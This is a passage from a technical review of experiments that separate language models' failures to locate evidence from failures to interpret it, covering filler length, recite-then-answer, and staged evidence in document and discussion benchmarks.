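*MUDDLE* (2026) describes a similar comparison with GPT-5 mini. Adding unrelated documents barely changed the model's score, while adding on-topic documents of the same length lowered it a little. How much of a drop is due to distraction rather than length also depends on how much of each passage the experimenter keeps. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026), replacing competing passages with unrelated ones raised a Qwen model's exact-match score by 4.5 points when the passages were 50 words long, but did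 not raise it when they were 80 words long.

Length is unlikely to matter much in PALRACE and OneStopQA, because their passages have a few hundred words at most and Liu found no harm from whitespace at 2,048 tokens. The research papers in QASPER are long enough that length could explain part of the gain from marked paragraphs.

### Does reciting the evidence show that a model located it?

Du and colleagues' recitation test checks wording strictly but makes the evidence easy to locate. The evidence was at the start of the input under the heading "Problem Description", and the model was told to recite the section with that heading, so it did not have to work out which text was relevant to the question. A reader who can copy out the storm sentence when told where it is may still overlook it when asked why Anna missed the ferry.

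The model also recited and answered in separate runs. On MMLU, it had to give the number of the right option immediately in the answering run, without first going back over the evidence or reasoning about it. In the recitation run, Du and colleagues instructed the model to think and answer after reciting, but they report only the recitations. The accuracy of those answers would show how often a model answers wrongly when it has just copied out the evidence.

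Finding a fact on request can be easier than finding it in the middle of a problem. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters long lists of keys and values. Some questions named the key, while others required the model to solve a maths problem to get the key and then look up its value. The models solved the maths well but were much worse at the lookup afterwards, even in the shortest lists. Many of these errors were failures to copy. The models often wrote a wrong value even when the experimenters inserted the correct key and the beginning of its entry into the model's reasoning.

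The arrangement with the evidence beside the question partly answers this objection. Its input contains only blanks, the evidence and the question, so the model has no other text to confuse with the evidence, and Llama still lost 19 points on MMLU. But this arrangement relies on whitespace, so it has the problem that Liu found.

Another limitation is that readers did not mark the evidence. Du and colleagues cut each problem in two, which guarantees that the evidence is complete and in one piece. This avoids the insufficient markings found in other experiments, but it makes the problems unlike real passages. An MMLU "passage" is just the body of an exam question, and answering it requires outside knowledge. The results show that length can impair a model's use of evidence, but not how much of the gain on a real document comes from length.

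### Recite, then answer

If length causes the harm, a model should improve when it shortens its own input. Du and colleagues first ask the model to copy the relevant text word for word, then give it a new prompt containing only the copied text and the question.

With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler to remove, so some of the benefit comes from something other than a shorter input.

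On RULER, a set of long-context tests, GPT-4o answered questions from a collection of documents. The method helped most on the harder of two question sets, where it raised accuracy at 32,000 tokens from 68.4% to 72.4%. The paper's abstract reports this 4-point gain as "up to 4%". On this set, the gain was 2.0 points at 4,000 tokens, 4.0 at 32,000 and 2.2 at 128,000. It should have kept growing with input length if shortening were the whole explanation. GPT-4o may have copied the wrong documents more often in the longest inputs, which would have offset the benefit. On the easier set, the method gained nothing at 128,000 tokens.

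The new prompt also leaves out the distracting documents, so its success does not show that length was the problem. *ReContext* (2026) describes a method that repeats selected evidence just before the answer but keeps the full text in the input. The method improved results for three models on eight datasets with 128,000-token inputs, even though it made the inputs slightly longer.

Recite-then-answer could improve the substitution test. Let R be a model's accuracy when it answers from the evidence it has copied out. The inputs behind R and G are both short and free of most distractions, so G − R mainly reflects how well the model chose its evidence. Mistral's GSM8K results give a rough idea of the difference this makes. Its accuracy fell by 35 points when it read the long input directly. With recite-then-answer, its accuracy was only 9.5 points lower on the long input than on the short one,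 close to the 10.7-point fall in its recitation score at 30,000 tokens. By this measure, finding and copying the evidence accounts for little more than a quarter of the loss.

### How large the effect is in newer models

Du and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or early 2025. In tests from 2026, text length affects average accuracy only slightly for the strongest models but sometimes greatly for others.

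Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. Each question was complete, so the models had no evidence to find. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on one benchmark, while a small Gemini model gained 8.5 on another.

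Scores on individual questions changed much more than the averages. Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times with the made-up words and 20 times without. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, scores on the worst-affected 10% of questions fell by an average of 26 points for GPT-5.4 and 10 for GPT-5.5, after a correction for random variation. Scores on other questions improved. So when marked evidence corrects an answer, the reason may be that the input changed, not that the model had missed the evidence.

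Models that reason at length before they answer can lose more, because filler shortens their reasoning. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put Shakespeare's plays in front of graduate-level science questions from a benchmark called GPQA-Diamond:

| Model | Accuracy, question alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 89.6% | 12,927 → 10,922 |
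| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% | 82.1% | 12,364 → 6,939 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1% | 82.6% | 3,638 → 2,047 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% | 78.0% | 11,121 → 7,619 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% | 57.6% | 10,762 → 3,711 |

Most of the reasoning missing with longer inputs was answer-checking. Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B, deleted the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time when the problem stood alone and 46% of the time when the problem followed 16,000 tokens of filler. The model had understood the problem in both cases but was less likely to double-check its answer after the filler. This is a failure to interpret, but the substitution test would classify it as a failure to locate because it appears only in long inputs.

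The same mechanism may explain why gpt-oss-120b lost 21 points here but only 2 on GPQA in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They had set the model's reasoning to the lowest level, so it had little reasoning to lose, and it scored 63.4% even without filler.

Some experiments found that added length had almost no effect. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, asked models to classify many short items and count the results. Filler that more than doubled the average item length barely changed the success rate, whereas adding items lowered it sharply. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), extending a prompt of visual puzzles from 99,000 to 790,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 2.2 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.6, and neither change was statistically significant. Since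 the shorter prompt was already very long, this comparison can't show whether the first 99,000 tokens lowered accuracy.

The closest 2026 counterpart to a gold-evidence test is by Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*. It uses BABILong, which hides simple facts about who went where and carried what among text from books. Arjmandi cut the inputs to a quarter of their length but kept every fact:

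| Model | Full text | A quarter of the text, all facts kept | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% | 1.7 |

The gains for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. The other two gains combine the effects of search, distraction and length, because Arjmandi did not replace the deleted text with neutral filler. When Arjmandi cut text from the middle without checking what it contained, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 92% to 31%, because the cuts also removed the facts.

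## Supplying the evidence in stages: discussion threads and long documents

The substitution test only separates locating from interpreting. C − G includes every error the model makes once it has the evidence, whether it misreads a number, misunderstands the question or adds incorrectly. A staged test divides C − G further. The experimenter gives the model the right region of the text, then smaller pieces of that region, then the facts a reader should take from them, and measures accuracy after each addition.

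For the ferry question, the region could be the third sentence and the smaller piece its words about the closed pier. The fact could be a plain statement that no boat could dock at Holm that morning. Suppose a model picks C ("The storm had damaged it") from the sentence and B from the plain statement. It can connect a fact to an option but could not extract the fact from the sentence. If G₁, G₂ and G₃ are the accuracies with the region, the pieces and the facts, then

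C − F = (G₁ − F) + (G₂ − G₁) + (G₃ − G₂) + (C − G₃)

The first bracket is the locating loss as before, and the other three together make up the interpreting loss.

### Questions about online discussions

*LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 1,462 four-option questions about 94 complete discussions from Hacker News, Stack Exchange and the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. A typical discussion has about 73,000 tokens. The questions are about how people respond to one another. In one discussion, someone proposes crowdfunding a billboard near Apple's headquarters to criticise its new design, and ten people reply. The model has to choose how many endorse the idea, push back or change the subject, and the correct answer is five, three and two. To work this out, a reader has to find the proposal and its replies, then recognise that a joke about the billboard's wording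 counts as support and a doubt about whether the town has billboards counts as opposition.

Twenty people with experience of analysing online discussions wrote the questions. For each question, the writer also recorded a rule for deciding the answer and marked the comments that support it. A second person then answered from the full discussion without seeing the rule or the marks, and agreed with the writer 91% of the time. A third person reviewed the disagreements, which led to the removal of 91 questions.

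| What the models received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question without the discussion (a subset of questions) | 38.0% |
| The full discussion | 43.9% |
| The same, with a region that a model had predicted | 44.9% |
| The same, with the region that people had marked | 55.0% |

Marking the region raised accuracy by 11 points, with nearly the same gain for weak and strong models. Liu and colleagues describe the marked region as additional information, so the models apparently still had the whole discussion, in which case a shorter input can't explain the gain. By Xia's formula, the full discussion gave the models only about a third of the benefit they got with the region marked.

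A region predicted by a model added only one point. In *SelfElicit*, by contrast, highlighting the sentences a model was already attending to had helped one model by almost 10 points. Here the gain depended on the region being correct, which suggests that the models often failed to find the relevant text.

Models lose more points from failing to interpret the text than from failing to find it, but how many more depends on what score is used as the ceiling. Five graduate students who read the full discussions answered 72.4% of a 150-question sample correctly. Interpreting accounts for 17 points if their score is the ceiling, and 45 points if the ceiling is 100%. The students' score is probably too low for a ceiling, because they also had to search tens of thousands of words.

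### Labels for each comment, and why the order matters

To divide the interpreting loss, Liu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 another kind of help on 510 questions from 30 discussions. They told it how each comment should count under the question's rule, for instance as endorsing the billboard or pushing back. These are its accuracies with and without each kind of help:

| | No labels | Correct label for each comment |
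|---|---|---|
| No region marked | 63.1% | 81.4% |
| Region marked | 66.7% | 98.6% |

They conclude that knowing where to look is not enough, because a model must also judge correctly how each comment counts. The table supports this, but the relative size of the two problems depends on the order in which one supplies the help:

| Order | Gain from the region | Gain from the labels |
|---|---|---|
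| Region first, then labels | 3.6 points | 31.9 points |
| Labels first, then region | 17.2 points | 18.3 points |

The region therefore accounts for between 10% and 48% of the same total gain, depending on the order in which the two kinds of help are given. If Opus counts the replies to the wrong comment and also misjudges some of them, neither marking the region nor supplying the labels will correct the count on its own. Whichever help comes second gets the credit for such questions, so the ordinary substitution test counts them as interpreting losses. Averaging the two orders gives 10.4 points for the region and 25.1 for the labels.

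The gain of 3.6 points is also less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

With the region and the labels, Opus often had little left to do but count, so 98.6% is not surprising. Besides correcting misreadings, the labels show how the question writer decided borderline cases. A reader could reasonably treat a doubt about whether the town has billboards as a side remark, but the writer's rule counts it as opposition. Neither the models nor the five students saw that rule. Giving Opus the rule without the labels would show how many errors came from deciding borderline cases differently from the writer.

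An audit of 50 errors that Opus made with the region marked has the same ambiguity. In 30 (60%), Opus had the right region but applied the question's criterion too broadly, too narrowly or otherwise wrongly. It misread the thread's structure in 8, broke a counting rule in 7 and followed a superficial cue in 5. With only 50 errors, the true share of criterion errors could be from about 46% to 74%. The 8 structural errors may also be locating failures, since a model that attaches a reply to the wrong comment is using the wrong evidence within the right region.

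Opus also did better when it had to go through similar stages itself, listing the relevant comments, labeling each one and then combining the labels. Its accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 63.1% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

### Pages, boxes and written facts

Documents with tables and charts add another possible failure, because the model has to read an image correctly before it can reason about its contents. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,124 questions about 273 PDF documents that average 51 pages. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, but 13 people answered them, marked the pages containing the evidence, drew boxes around the relevant regions and wrote out the facts in those regions. They could consult a Gemini model's output when checking their work, and two senior reviewers made the final decisions.

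The markings seem fairly complete. Four other people checked 150 model outputs for evidence the annotators had missed, and found something essential in only four of the outputs.

Feng and colleagues then tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL-235B and Ministral3-8B in three cumulative stages. They first cut the document down to the marked pages, then added the coordinates of the boxes, and finally added the written facts.

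Sonnet answered about 70% of the questions correctly from full documents. The marked pages added 4.1 points, some of which may come from the shorter input. Adding the boxes and facts raised accuracy to 92.0%, so about 17 of the 22 points gained came after the page stage. Qwen scored 51% with full documents and gained 11.6 points from the pages. Ministral rose from 36% with full documents to 78.6% with the pages, boxes and facts.

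For all four models, supplying the facts brought the largest gain, while adding the boxes to the pages helped little. Feng and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is extracting facts rather than finding the right region.

Their examples give a reason to doubt the second half of that conclusion. Sonnet drew large boxes that happened to include the right row of a table when it had the full document, but drew a smaller box around the wrong row when it had only the marked pages. GPT-5.4 made the same kind of error on a financial table. In both cases the model had the right page but failed to find the right place on it.

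The coordinates should have prevented such errors, but the models received them as text. To use them, a model has to turn four numbers between 0 and 1 into a place on an image, and it may be bad at that. The small gain from the boxes therefore doesn't show that the models could already find the right region. Cropping the image to the marked region would be a better test.

Someone who writes the fact "revenue in 2023 was $5.2 billion" has already chosen the row, read the number and put it into words. Giving the model such facts therefore removes both any remaining search within the page and the difficulty of reading it, and sometimes comes close to giving the answer.

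Much of the difficulty seems to be visual. The researchers examined nearly 200 errors and sorted them by the stage at which the model first went wrong. Among the errors where the model found roughly the right region but stated a wrong fact, 76.5% were misreadings of tables, charts, printed text or other visual material. Among those where the facts were largely usable but the answer was wrong, 30.3% came from misunderstanding the question and 27.3% from faulty reasoning or calculation. In a plain-text passage the visual errors would mostly disappear, so misstated facts would probably matter much less.

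### Whole tables typed out by hand

A model given a typed copy of a table doesn't have to read an image, but it still has to choose the row and column. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such copies in a test based on 15,000 questions about charts, tables and complex page layouts. People wrote all the questions, marked the supporting pages and elements for nearly all of them, and typed more than 4,000 tables into spreadsheets.

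They tested nine models on 1,452 of the questions. Here are seven of the nine, with partly correct answers counting half:

| Model | No document | All pages | Marked pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 79.1% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1% | 78.9% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 75.4% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0% | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
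| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 13.2% | 53.2% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1% | 28.2% | 39.1% |

For Opus 5.5, page-level locating accounts for 2.6 points and everything else for 18.3. This slightly understates the locating loss, because the chart questions come from single-page documents in which there is no page to find. Without them, the gain from marked pages would be about 3.6 points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and MUSE Glimmer, the marked pages were worth 18 and 21 points. (The models read documents of more than eight pages in batches and then combined their findings, so some of their losses may come from that procedure.)

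For 9.2% of the questions, none of the nine models gave a full answer even with the marked pages. Table questions make up 37% of the test but 62% of these unsolved questions. Some of the reference answers may be wrong, but results with the typed tables show that reading is a large part of the problem. When Sourati and colleagues added these tables to the marked pages, accuracy on table questions rose by 13.2 points for GPT-5.4, which was not among the nine, and by 14.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

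Tables in financial reports were the hardest. GPT-5.4 scored 27.7% on them from the page images alone and 68.5% when it also had typed copies of the tables. On tables in academic documents, typed copies added only 5.7 points. The experimenters supplied typed copies only of tables the annotators had cited, so the copies also showed the model which table mattered. The model still had to pick the cells and do any calculation, and it lost almost a third of the available score on financial tables with the typed copies.

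### How the balance shifts with the material

The share of errors due to locating also depends on whether the model searches the text itself or a separate program searches first. Xia gave three models 500 questions from 2Wiki in two forms. In one, the model received the full set of paragraphs. In the other, it received only the three pieces of text that a word-matching search program had ranked highest. A set of automatic rules then classified each answer. These are the shares of all answers that the rules classed as locating failures:

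| Model | Full text | Three pieces from the search program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.8% | 40.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 1.2% | 43.0% |

When the search program supplied the text, it probably caused many of these failures by not retrieving the evidence the model needed.

The low figures for full text are doubtful. Gemma's average F1 rose from 53.7 with the full text to 78.3 with only the marked evidence, and the substitution test would attribute all 24.6 points to locating the evidence. The rules instead classed 43.2% of Gemma's answers as failures to combine the evidence. Both could be partly right, because evidence is also easier to combine when the model sees nothing else. But in a check, the automatic labels often differed from people's judgements, and Xia uses them only as a rough description. Readers also did not mark all the evidence, since 2Wiki's evidence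 paths come partly from structured data.

Xia also placed evidence at ten evenly spaced positions in artificial texts. A program wrote these texts, so the location of the evidence was certain. The table gives the fraction of the evidence's benefit that each model still got from the full text:

| Length of text | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
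| 8,000 tokens | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 16,000 tokens | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 32,000 tokens | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Xia interprets the decline as a growing failure to locate and use evidence in long texts. The decline also fits a simpler explanation, that only about the last 4,800 tokens reached the models, in which case the fractions would be 1.00, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.15.

The results by position also suggest that the start of the input was cut off. At 32,000 tokens, the two Qwen models got the full benefit when the evidence was in the last tenth of the text, about half when it was in the tenth before that, and almost none when it was anywhere earlier. The software was set to accept 32,768 tokens, so any cut would have been accidental. But if the text was cut, the models did not overlook the missing evidence, because they never received it. Asking a model to repeat the first line of its input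 would show whether this happened.

Memory systems, which let a model answer questions about past conversations, show a similar contrast between the search and what follows it. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA*, built a system that breaks conversations into short facts and searches them in several rounds. A language model checks what the search finds, and the accepted facts go to the model that answers. Two benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, come with labels for the turns of conversation that contain the evidence. These are the results with Qwen3-30B as the answering model:

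| Benchmark | Marked turns found | Right answers | Right answers from the whole history, without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 80.5% | 77.4% | 74.9% |
| LongMemEval-S | 98.9% | 71.3% | 54.8% |

On LongMemEval-S, the search found nearly every marked turn, but more than a quarter of the answers were wrong, so missing turns can explain few of those errors. On LoCoMo, the search missed about a fifth of the marked turns, which could explain many more errors.

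Errors that remain after a successful search may have causes other than misreading by the answering model. The system stores extracted facts instead of the original wording, so a detail may have been lost before the search began. The checking model may also have rejected a useful fact. Replacing the stored facts with the original turns, and then bypassing the check, would separate these causes.

The memory system scored 16.5 points higher than a model given the whole history on LongMemEval-S, but only 2.5 points higher on LoCoMo. The evidence in LongMemEval-S was therefore easy for the search system to find but apparently hard for a model reading everything at once. The comparison is rough, because the whole-history scores did not come from Deng and colleagues' own runs.

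### What a page-sized marking hides

Whether a model counts as having located the evidence depends on the size of the marked unit, such as a page or a region within it. On full documents in *DocScope*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 90.1% of the marked pages and GPT-5.4 found 72.4%. But on correctly found pages, the boxes GPT-5.4 drew matched the marked regions better than Sonnet's did, with an F1 of 57.4 compared with 44.5.

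This affects the diagnosis of individual errors. In one VELD-QA condition, a search program passed three pages to each model. On questions where those three included every marked page, Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored 25.9 points lower than with the marked pages alone, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only 2 to 4 points. In 87% of the Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but gave the wrong value.

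When evidence is marked by page, these errors count as failures to interpret. But as with the marked paragraphs in QASPER, page markings can't show whether the model used the wrong row or misinterpreted the right one.

Marking only the cell would create the opposite problem, because a number without its column heading or unit may not be enough for anyone to answer the question. For a table, two workable stages would be the full page and then the relevant row with its headings.
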